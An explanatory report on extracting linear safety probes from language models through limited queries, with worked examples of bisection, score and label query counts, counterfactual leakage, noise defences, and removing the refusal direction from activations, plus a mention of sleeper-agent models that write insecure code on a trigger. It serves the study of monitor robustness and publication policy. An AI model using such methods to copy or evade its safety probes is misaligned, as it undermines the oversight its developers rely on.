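# Recovering internal directions from limited queries, and whether safety probes should be released

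## What is an internal direction, and what would it mean to recover one?

Before a language model produces its next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. Many properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a review is favourable, correspond roughly to directions in the space of those lists. Three kinds of tools use these directions. A safety probe measures how far a text lies along a direction and flags the text if it passes a threshold. A steering vector shifts the model's numbers along a direction while it runs, to change what it writes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides thousands of directions at once.

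A developer who runs a safety probe has to decide whether to publish it. If it is published, outsiders could test the probe and find its faults, but they could also study it to evade it. How much publication reveals depends on what outsiders could already rebuild by querying the system or working on a related model. "Rebuild" can mean several things, and outsiders differ a good deal in what they have to work with.

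### Activations and directions

A model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token carries a vector of d numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is one token's vector after a given layer. In the models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), d ranges from 3,584 to 5,120. An activation can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, with the d numbers as its coordinates. A direction is a vector of length one in that space.

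A property lies along a direction v when moving that way means more of the property. The amount is the projection v·x: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. Different cats all give activations with a large projection on a "furriness" direction, and on another for pointy ears, so they end up near one another. Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) writes it as a sum:

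x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here c is the same for every text, the v's are nearly perpendicular directions, and each α is the amount of one ingredient. The number of ingredients can far exceed d, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of ingredients can grow exponentially with the number of neurons while the next layer still reads each one linearly.

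Researchers don't yet know why training would produce such an arrangement. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports two suggestions. Training may favor information that is easy to retrieve, though this is still speculation, or linear structure may come from pairs that often occur together in the training data. In the models tested, the relation between country and capital is linear, but the relation between company and chief executive, which occur together less often, is not. Some properties have other shapes. Models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers in addition problems on a spiral.

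A probe's accuracy also depends on how one defines the property. Researchers trained probes on a model of the board game Othello to predict which squares held black pieces and which held white. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate. When they instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has to specify the model, the layer, the property and the texts. This applies to safety directions too. "The harmfulness direction" is shorthand for a direction at one layer of one model, fitted to one set of labelled examples.

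### Difference in means, on four points

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations of texts that have the property, average those of texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose d is 2 and there are four texts.

| Text | Activation x | Projection on (1, 0) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| harmless B | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
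| harmful C | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| harmful D | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |

The harmless average is (2, 2) and the harmful average is (4, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the direction (1, 0).

In real models two texts can be enough. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with models it had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to write insecure code. Its researchers took a question asking whether the assistant was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted. They then projected the activations of other prompts onto the result. This separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%. (AUC is the chance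 that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5, or 50%, is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Many directions detect a property when it dominates the activations, and Anthropic warned that the way it planted the trigger might have made this property unusually prominent.

### How the three tools use a direction

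A linear probe computes a score, w·x + b, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, usually zero. The weights w set the direction and b shifts the cut-off. On the four points, w = (1, −1) and b = −1 separate the classes perfectly, giving −1 for both harmless texts and +1 for both harmful ones. The difference in means ranks harmless B above harmful C, so its AUC is only 0.75. The probe does better because w is perpendicular to the diagonal along which the points in each class spread out. As Tsatsos notes, a move perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, so harmless A and harmless B get the same score even though they are far apart.

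Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation x, so the model continues from x + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, this moves harmless A exactly onto harmful C and harmless B exactly onto harmful D.

An SAE does some of each. It is a small network that someone trains to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give it in two steps:

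z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, produces z, a list of feature strengths, most of which the function σ keeps at zero. The second, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation from the few nonzero strengths. Each feature therefore has two directions. Its column of W_enc detects the feature in the activation, and its row of W_dec is what the feature contributes to the activation when present. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which fairly describes the encoder. Liu and Deng insist on considering both directions, since a feature can be interpretable from one and obscure from the other. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), they could interpret many features by the input tokens that activate them and almost none by the output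 tokens they promote. In the late layers, the reverse was true.

### A good detector need not be a good lever

Moving harmless A's activation by (1, −1), along the probe's direction, puts it at (1, −1). The probe now flags it as harmful, because x₁ − x₂ is 2, the same as for a harmful text. But no text of either kind has an activation there, and the rest of the model may not treat the point as harmful.

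Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this gap in three open-weight models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a series of directions running from a tilted probe to the plain difference in means, and compared their steering effects at an equal disturbance to unrelated text. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But the difference in means was better at steering towards truthful answers, where the best probe had only 21 to 64% of its effect. The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

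Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a starker split between detection and control in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. They asked it about places and things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Probes distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the detecting direction was about 83° from the one that made the model decline to answer. Pushing along the difference in means did not help either, and made the model fabricate more. In the same model, though, a single direction both detected whether code was plain or fenced and switched the format.

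Part of the explanation may be that most movements inside a model have little effect on its output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how strongly the output of four models responds to small pushes in every direction. The response was concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Probes often pointed in other directions. Restricting probe training to the responsive directions raised median steering performance by 17 to 118% and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction between SAE features that respond to the input and those that affect the output, and recommends the latter for steering.

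So publishing a probe that detects a concept differs from publishing a direction that steers the model, but anyone who can record activations can get the second with little extra work. The labelled texts used to train a probe also give the difference in means, by subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying an ideal probe's w by the covariance matrix of the activations (the table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together) also gives the difference in means. For the four points, that matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

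### Two senses of recovery

For an outsider trying to recover a hidden direction, success can mean getting close to the direction itself. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. For vectors of length one, it equals the projection of one onto the other, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. Galeone and colleagues put this at 0.02 for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore well above chance, although the two directions are still nearly perpendicular.

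Success can also mean getting the same verdicts on ordinary inputs. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out the standard list of goals for copying a classifier. A functionally equivalent copy agrees with the original on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with it on inputs of a given kind, including those the original gets wrong. A copy with high task accuracy gives correct answers, whether or not the original does. They rank these goals from hardest to easiest, and exclude copying the parameters exactly because that is generally impossible through queries alone. For example, doubling both w and b in a linear probe changes no verdict, so verdicts can reveal at most the direction of w and the cut-off relative to its length.

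A probe can succeed in one sense of recovery and fail in the other. If each of the four texts has a third coordinate of zero, a probe with weights (1, −1, 5) returns exactly the same verdicts as (1, −1, 0), although the cosine between them is 0.27. The weights (1, −0.4, 0) are much closer, with a cosine of 0.92, but they rank harmless B above harmful C, so no threshold can separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones. An error in the weights matters only if it lies in a direction along which activations vary.

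Real models behave like this. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors of invented names that both worked almost perfectly, though the cosine between them was only 0.11. Tsatsos compared base models with versions that had received further training, and found that the difference in means for unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° (cosines of roughly 0.96 to 0.82). A probe carried over unchanged still kept its AUC to within 0.03 on the kind of prompts it was trained on. AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts, so equal verdicts would also require the cut-off b to carry over.

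The sense of recovery that matters depends on the purpose. To predict when an alarm will sound, an outsider needs to match the hidden probe's verdicts. A surrogate probe, which the outsider trains to stand in for the hidden one, may do this even if the two probes' directions have low cosine similarity. Changing the model's behaviour requires a direction that alters the behaviour when the model's activations are shifted along it.

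### Inversion

Inversion is the use of a direction against its purpose, by reversing it or by removing it from the activations. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use an operation of this form for a benign end, to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender:

x′ = x − (x·v)v + λv

The subtraction removes the component of x along v, and the last term adds back a chosen amount λ. Setting λ to zero removes the property to the extent that v represents it, and making λ negative runs the model with the opposite property. The best-known target is the refusal direction, because removing it stops a chat model from declining harmful requests.

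On the four points, removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 0) and (0, 4) for both the harmless and the harmful texts, so no later computation could distinguish the classes. Removing the probe's direction instead makes x₁ − x₂ zero everywhere, so the probe can no longer separate the classes. But the harmful texts are then at (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the class averages still differ, so disabling a probe doesn't necessarily delete the property it detects. Both removals require write access to the activations, which most users of a commercial model do not have.

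### Four positions an outsider can be in

Auditors distinguish white-box access to a model's weights and activations from black-box access to only its inputs and outputs. Deciding whether to publish probes requires a finer division.

Some outsiders have the model's weights. They can record its activations on any text, fit their own probe, compute a difference in means, and add or remove directions, all without access to anyone else's probe.

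Other outsiders have the base model of a closed fine-tune. A company may take an open-weight model, train it further, and offer the result only as a service with its own probe attached. An outsider can then read activations only from the base model. Tsatsos's pairs of models can be used to study this case because both models in each pair are open, so one can test how well a direction found in the base model works in its successor.

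Users of a closed model that visibly blocks requests can send text and see whether the service stops it. Each request is therefore a label query, which the classifier answers only with yes or no. If the service displayed the probe's score, users could make score queries, which are far more informative. In both cases, the user chooses the text but never sees the activation x that it produces.

In the last position, an outsider uses a closed model that logs silently. The alarm goes to the provider and the user gets the same reply with or without it, so none of the user's queries are informative. Google's Gemini is a closed model with probes of this general type. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes activation probes against cyber misuse. Whether Gemini's users can learn anything from an alarm depends on how the service responds to it. Even without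 informative queries, an outsider who knows what a harmful request looks like can write a few hundred of them and train a surrogate probe on some other model. Jagielski and colleagues advise assuming that an attacker understands the task as well as the designer does.

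## How many queries does it take to recover a linear classifier?

A linear probe is a linear classifier that raises an alarm when w·x + b is above zero. Suppose an outsider can submit any list of d numbers as x and see the answer. Users of a language model can choose only the text, but this idealized case allows an exact count of the queries needed. If each answer is a score, the outsider needs d + 1 queries to recover w and b. If each answer is only yes or no, they need roughly ten times as many. If the service also returns an explanation with each answer, one or two queries can be enough.

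The linear classifier is the best understood of the few kinds of model for which theory can say precisely how many queries recovery takes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current theory cannot quantify how hard models in general are to copy through their answers.

### Score queries

Each score gives one equation in the unknowns w and b. If d is 2 and the hidden classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, three queries are enough to recover it.

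| Input x | Score w·x + b | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | b = −5 |
| (1, 0) | −2 | w₁ = −2 + 5 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | w₂ = −1 + 5 = 4 |

Two queries are not enough, because w₂ could still be any number after the first two rows. In d dimensions there are d weights and one offset, and each score removes one unknown, so d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient. The only condition is that no score can be worked out from the others, and random inputs almost always meet it. The outsider can choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch.

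Many services show a probability p instead of the raw score s. In logistic regression, the standard classifier of this type, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The number of queries needed stays the same, because each probability converts back to a score by s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regressions that they had trained on public data sets, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, copying a model would have cost less than ten cents. They also copied their own handwritten-digit classifier, which ran on Amazon's live service. It had ten classes, each with 64 weights and an offset, and copying it took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

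Rounding the probabilities is a poor defense. For the three inputs in the table, a service that rounded to two decimals would show 0.01, 0.12 and 0.27. The outsider would calculate w = (2.60, 3.60) and b = −4.60. This w is about 11% too short, but its cosine similarity with the true one is above 0.999. Most of the error comes from the first input, where the service rounded 0.0067 up to 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on classifiers with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one that saw only the predicted class.

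### Label queries

A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the boundary w·x + b = 0 the input is on, but the outsider can find a point on the boundary by bisection. They start with one input that raises the alarm and one that doesn't, query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends get different answers, and repeat. Each step halves the segment that contains the boundary point.

In the example, the boundary crosses the horizontal axis at 1.667 and the vertical axis at 1.25. If the outsider starts with a segment of length 3 along each axis, five bisections place the first crossing between 1.594 and 1.688, and another five place the second between 1.219 and 1.313. The line through the two midpoints gives a direction less than one degree from the true w. This takes thirteen label queries, ten for the bisections and three for the ends of the segments, whereas three score queries gave the exact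 answer. Labels also leave the length of w unknown.

In d dimensions, d points determine the boundary, just as two points determine a line. Finding each point by bisection takes about log₂(1/ε) label queries, where ε is the final interval's length as a fraction of the first, so the total is about d·log₂(1/ε). For d = 4,096, which is within the range of the models Tsatsos studied, ten bisections per point narrow each interval to about a thousandth of its original length. This takes roughly 41,000 label queries, compared with 4,097 score queries.

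Experiments agree well with the formula. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) used labels alone to recover the direction of w to within 1/10,000 for a 64-dimensional classifier. The formula gives 850 queries for this, and they used 900, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. Tramèr and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's (2005) line-search method. It needed about 2,050 label queries on average, or fifty for each unknown, for the models that had taken 41 score queries. They also repeatedly trained a copy and queried the inputs on which it was least certain. With 827 queries on average, this gave copies that matched over 99% of the original models' verdicts.

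The older method needs more queries partly because it searches along the axes. If w were (3, 0.004), the boundary would cross the vertical axis at 1,250, and the outsider would have to search that far. The number of queries therefore grows as the smallest weight shrinks, though only logarithmically. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a method that tracks which classifiers still fit the answers and constructs each new input to rule out as many of them as possible, without depending on the axes.

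### Why labels cannot do much better

Could a cleverer method get by with far fewer labels? A counting argument rules this out. An outsider who asks q yes/no questions can end up with at most 2^q different records of answers, and so with at most 2^q different guesses at w. Suppose a guess is good enough if it is within an angle ε of the true direction, measured in radians. In d dimensions, the directions that close to any one guess make up less than ε^(d−1) of all directions. The guesses have to cover every direction the provider might have chosen, so

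2^q · ε^(d−1) ≥ 1, and therefore q ≥ (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε).

For d = 4,096 and an angle of 1/1,024, this is 40,950 queries, compared with 40,960 for bisection. The two counts are clearly of the same order, but they match this closely partly by coincidence, because ε is an angle here and the length of an interval in the bisection count.

*Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for boundaries through the origin and normally distributed inputs. The bound holds even if the outsider picks questions at random, adapts them to earlier answers, or accepts a copy that isn't linear. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives a method for these boundaries that needs close to the fewest possible labels when inputs are uniformly distributed.

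The same counting argument explains why scores reveal so much more than yes-or-no answers. A score with many decimals carries dozens of bits of information, while a yes or no carries one. A probability rounded to two decimals takes one of 101 values, so it carries less than seven bits. An outsider who saw only such probabilities would therefore need more than 6,000 queries to reach the same precision in 4,096 dimensions. That is 50% more than with exact scores, but still a small fraction of the 41,000 needed with yes-or-no answers.

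### What a smaller budget buys

An outsider may not need to know the direction of w to within a thousandth of a radian. To see how accurately a few hundred queries can recover it, suppose the boundary passes through the origin (b = 0) and w has length one. The outsider draws every coordinate of every input x from a standard normal distribution, records y = +1 for each yes and y = −1 for each no, and averages the products y·x.

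Measured along w, each product is positive, because y always has the same sign as w·x. Its average is the average size of a standard normal number, √(2/π), or about 0.80. In any direction perpendicular to w, the products are positive as often as negative and tend to cancel out. After n queries, what remains in each of these directions is a random error with variance 1/n. There are d − 1 such directions, so the errors together have a length of about √(d/n). Dividing the part along w by the length of the whole average gives

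cosine ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + d/n).

Scores from n random inputs determine only the part of w that lies in the n-dimensional space those inputs span. The best guess has a cosine similarity of about √(n/d) with w until n reaches d, when the guess becomes exact. For d = 4,096, the two compare as follows.

| Queries n | Cosine from scores | Cosine from averaged labels | Verdicts that the label-based copy gets right |
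|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 71% |
| 40,960 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 88% |

The last column assumes normally distributed inputs, for which two boundaries through the origin at an angle θ classify a share θ/180° of inputs differently. A cosine of 0.24 is about fifteen times what an unrelated direction would typically have, but a copy with that cosine matches the original on only 58% of inputs, which is only slightly better than chance. On real activations, agreement can be much higher or lower at the same cosine.

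With 400 queries, the outsider does almost as well with labels as with scores, because either way the queries explore only 400 of 4,096 dimensions. Hiding the score therefore matters mainly against someone who can make thousands of queries, since someone limited to a few hundred would recover little of the direction even with scores.

Averaging is a poor way to reach high precision, because halving the error takes four times as many queries. Reducing the angular error to 1/1,024 would take about 6.7 billion queries, compared with 41,000 for bisection. However, averaging is hard to disrupt, and its queries don't need to adapt to earlier answers.

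All these counts also assume that the outsider starts with no knowledge of w. Any knowledge that narrows the possibilities reduces the number of queries needed. For example, if the outsider knows that w is a combination of k given directions, only k weights are unknown, and k + 1 score queries suffice.

Recovery takes even fewer queries if w is one entry in a public list. Suppose it is one of 65,536 features in a published sparse autoencoder, and that b is zero. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,536, the counting argument requires only 16 labels. Random queries work nearly as well. Two perpendicular directions give the same label on half of all random inputs, so each answer eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 26 answers, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is about one in a thousand. Features that point in similar directions would take longer to tell apart, and a probe trained on labelled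 examples need not match any single feature. Still, the gap between 26 and 41,000 shows how much the number of queries depends on what is already public.

### Explanations reveal more than verdicts

Some services explain their decisions, often because customers or regulators want them to. A common type of explanation highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the result. It usually starts from the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the input. The gradient of w·x + b is w for every input, so a single explanation reveals all the weights, and b can then be calculated from one score.

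This also works if the output is a probability p, whose gradient is p(1 − p)w. At the input (1, 1), the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.881. The gradient there is (0.315, 0.420). Dividing it by 0.881 × 0.119 gives w = (3, 4), and subtracting 3 + 4 = 7 from the score gives b = 2 − 7 = −5.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) compared gradient queries with ordinary queries on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Recovering a one-layer model took either one gradient query plus one ordinary query to find the scale, or 784 ordinary queries. They call the ordinary queries "membership queries", a term that usually refers to yes/no questions, but theirs returned the model's numerical output and so are score queries in this report's terms. With yes/no answers, recovery would have taken thousands of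 queries.

Gradient queries have a smaller advantage over ordinary ones when the model is more complicated. To reach 95% accuracy with a copy of a small convolutional network, Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. For two much larger image classifiers, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over nearby inputs, which some services might do to make their explanations easier to read, made practically no difference.

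Another type of explanation is the counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that would reverse the classifier's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant how much more income they would have needed. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the number of queries needed to recover the classifier depends on how the service measures the size of a change.

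With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough. The shortest path from any point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so it runs parallel to w. For the input (0, 0), the example classifier's nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). From this the outsider gets w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, which are the original values divided by 5. One label query shows which side raises the alarm. The result holds for any differentiable distance, meaning one whose contours have no corners.

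The outsider learns much less with other distances. If distance is the sum of the changes to all coordinates, the shortest move to the boundary changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The counterfactual for (0, 0) is then (0, 1.25), which gives the outsider one point on the boundary and shows that w₂ is at least as large as w₁. If distance is the largest single change, the shortest move changes both coordinates equally, to (0.714, 0.714), which gives the outsider a different boundary point and the signs of the weights. In either case the outsider has to collect d independent boundary points. Otto and colleagues do this in d + 1 counterfactual queries, or 2d − 1 if the first inputs happen to lie on the boundary. For d = 4,096, the choice of distance raises the number of queries from one to 4,097.

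Robust counterfactuals lie far enough past the boundary for the verdict to survive small errors. They increase the number of queries needed to one counterfactual and one label query for differentiable distances, and to d + 1 of each for other distances. Both counts assume that the outsider knows how large a margin the service adds. Even the highest count is far below the 41,000 queries that labels alone would take, because a counterfactual gives a boundary point in one step, while bisection can only approach one.

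### Deliberately wrong answers

A provider could try to protect a classifier by reversing each label with probability ρ. If it decides independently each time, even for repeated queries, the outsider can repeat every query and take the majority answer. With labels of ±1, the average answer has an expected value of 1 − 2ρ times the true label. The average of k answers varies by about 1/√k, so k has to be several times 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that a plan with q queries needs at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ) times as many under this noise, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

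Better methods need fewer queries. When 40% of the answers were reversed, these methods needed 36,546 queries to recover the 64-dimensional classifier to the same precision, about forty times as many as without reversals, and the price rose from $0.09 to $3.65. A safety probe that gave wrong verdicts 40% of the time would be useless to its owner and still inexpensive to copy.

If the provider always gives the same answer to the same question, the outsider learns nothing by repeating it. Averaging over random inputs still works because it never repeats a question. Random reversals multiply the average's component along w by 1 − 2ρ and leave the errors unchanged, so the outsider needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many queries to get the same cosine. That is 25 times as many for ρ = 0.4, but only 1.23 times as many for ρ = 0.05, a rate an owner might tolerate.

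A subtler defence concentrates errors near the boundary, where they most hinder an attacker. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed in 2014 that a service should draw a slightly different w for every query. Inputs far from the boundary would still get the right answer almost every time, so ordinary users would notice little. But bisection and similar methods close in on the boundary, where the answers are nearly random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this defence defeated the most efficient methods they tested. The answers were wrong about half the time on the inputs those methods chose, so a majority vote didn't help.

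Averaging got past this defence too, since most random inputs are not especially near the boundary. It took up to 10,000 queries to get within about 0.1 of the true direction, and about 10 million to get within 0.001. The defence means that a very precise copy takes a very large number of queries, but it does much less against an outsider who is satisfied with a rough one. These query counts don't show how good a copy someone needs to evade a probe.

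### Choosing inputs freely or from a fixed pool

The methods so far let the outsider invent inputs. An outsider who can only choose from a fixed collection may need many more labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the two cases for linear classifiers in two dimensions. To reduce the share of wrong verdicts to ε, an outsider who can invent inputs needs a number of labels proportional to ln(1/ε), while one limited to a fixed collection can need a number proportional to 1/ε.

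If 1,000 points are evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. A classifier with that line as its boundary returns yes for the separated point and no for the rest. An outsider who can query only these points may need 999 queries to find the separated one, because each no rules out only the point queried.

An outsider who can ask about any point can choose ones far outside the circle. From far enough away, the circle looks like a dot with the boundary right next to it, so nearly half of all directions get a yes. The outsider first asks about two distant points on opposite sides of the circle, and almost certainly gets one yes and one no. Nine bisections then find each end of the yes half to within the spacing of the points in the pool, and the middle of that half gives the direction of the special point. The whole search takes about twenty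 queries. Doubling the number of points in the pool adds only two queries, but it doubles the work for someone limited to the pool.

Wang and Dughmi prove their result for two dimensions with a short geometric argument. Earlier work had shown that choosing queries freely gives the same exponential reduction in queries in any number of dimensions. Wang and Dughmi leave open what happens when some answers are wrong.

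*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) reports that, even with a fixed pool, about d·log(1/ε) labels are enough if the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are normally distributed or similarly well spread. The number can be much higher when one answer is rare. If only a share p of inputs gets a yes, an outsider with a pool of m inputs may need about d/(p·log m) labels. For d = 4,096, one yes per thousand inputs and a pool of a million, this is around 300,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

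Safety probes rarely flag ordinary traffic, because few requests are harmful. An outsider who sampled everyday prompts would waste nearly all of their queries on inputs the probe doesn't flag. But outsiders who know what the probe is meant to detect can write harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers, which makes positive results common without requiring them to control the activations.

Even someone who can't choose the inputs can learn the classifier's answers on inputs they haven't seen. If one input gets a yes and another a no, then on the line through them, every point beyond the first is also a yes and every point beyond the second is also a no. Otto and colleagues extend this to any number of answers and give a fast test for whether the known answers already determine the answer on a new input. This can save queries for an outsider who only wants to predict alarms, and it doesn't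 require estimating w.

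## What changes when the classifier sits inside a language model?

The query counts for a linear classifier apply when the outsider chooses x, knows x, and gets an answer that depends only on w·x + b. All three conditions can fail when the classifier is a safety probe inside a language model. The outsider submits text, the model turns it into activations, the probe combines the scores of many tokens, and the service may show a refusal or nothing.

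How much a probe is protected by sitting inside a language model depends mainly on whether the outsider has the model's weights. An outsider with the weights can compute every activation, so recovering the probe's direction w becomes something like ordinary regression again. An outsider without them cannot recover w in the model's own coordinates from any set of outputs, but may still be able to predict the probe's verdicts.

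### Text instead of vectors

Bisection requires querying the classifier at the point halfway between two activations. A user can submit only text, and almost certainly no text produces that activation.

*Steering* a model raises the same question, since it also moves an activation to a new point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on this to prove that adding a steering vector almost surely moves an activation to a point that no text can produce. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window accepts only finitely many texts, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space. The result holds for random vectors and for the difference in means. Someone could choose a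 vector that lands on another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely break at the next.

The proof concerns only exact matches, so it would hold even if some text came within a millionth of the steered activation. The experiments therefore matter more in practice. In three open-weight models, Mishra and colleagues tried to work backwards from steered activations to a prompt, and to imitate steering by filling the prompt with examples. Neither method came close to matching the steered activations. A better search might, but the result is a good reason not to assume that prompting can do everything steering can.

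Outsiders have plenty of texts to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. But users of a closed model can't tell where any of these texts lies in activation space, so they can't pick the most informative one.

### Which part of w the answers reveal

Suppose that all the activations texts can produce lie in a subspace S of the d-dimensional space. Split the probe's weights into w = u + r, where u lies in S and r is perpendicular to it. Then r·x = 0 for every activation x that a text can produce, so

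w·x + b = u·x + b.

The scores depend on u but not on r. If the activations also share a constant offset c outside S, r adds the same number, r·c, to every score, and the outsider can treat that number as part of b. Either way, the outsider can predict the verdict on every text from u and the adjusted b, without ever learning r.

In practice, the subspace that activations fill can be almost the whole space. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recorded the final activations of GPT-2 Small, an early open-weight OpenAI model, on 10,000 queries and found that they filled 757 of its 768 dimensions. A direction chosen without regard to the 11 missing dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.993 with its recoverable part. At higher numerical precision, the activations filled all 768 dimensions but varied very little along the last dozen.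 The classifier's weights along such dimensions can be recovered only if its scores are precise enough. If activations vary by only 0.001 along some direction, a weight of 1 in that direction moves the score by about 0.001, which an exact score would reveal but a score rounded to two decimals usually wouldn't.

Steering can depend on parts of a probe's weights that don't affect its predictions. Probes with weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) gave the same verdicts on the four points with a third coordinate of zero. But if a later layer makes the model refuse whenever the third coordinate is large, adding a large enough multiple of (1, −1, 5) to an activation would cause refusals, while adding a multiple of (1, −1, 0) would not. Because no text changes the third coordinate, the verdicts can't be used to determine which weights the probe has or how later layers would react to a change in that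 coordinate.

A steered model's behaviour doesn't uniquely determine the steering direction either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the matrix J of rates at which the model's outputs change with each coordinate of an activation. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect on the outputs, at least for small changes to the activation. In two open-weight models, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness. On average this changed the measured trait by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared the difference-in-means vector with one computed by another method. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

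That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors pointing in very different directions would also appear equivalent if neither changed the text much. The argument from J is stronger, but Shafran and Geva's results suggest that J changes with the prompt, so a component that has no effect for one prompt may matter for another.

### One score from many tokens

A text of n tokens has n activations at every layer, and a probe has to turn them into one score. For example, if a text has three tokens, which score −3, 1 and 4, the probe has to combine those three numbers into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, compares several ways of doing this with activations from a middle layer.

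| Design | How it combines the token scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all tokens | 0.67 |
| Exponential moving average | Running average that starts at zero and moves halfway to each new score; the probe takes its highest value | 1.88 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average over any window of adjacent tokens (here, two) | 2.5 |
| Attention | Weighted average, with weights computed from the activations (here, 1 : 1 : 8) | 3 |
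| MultiMax | Highest single token for each scoring unit, or head, added up over heads (here, one) | 4 |

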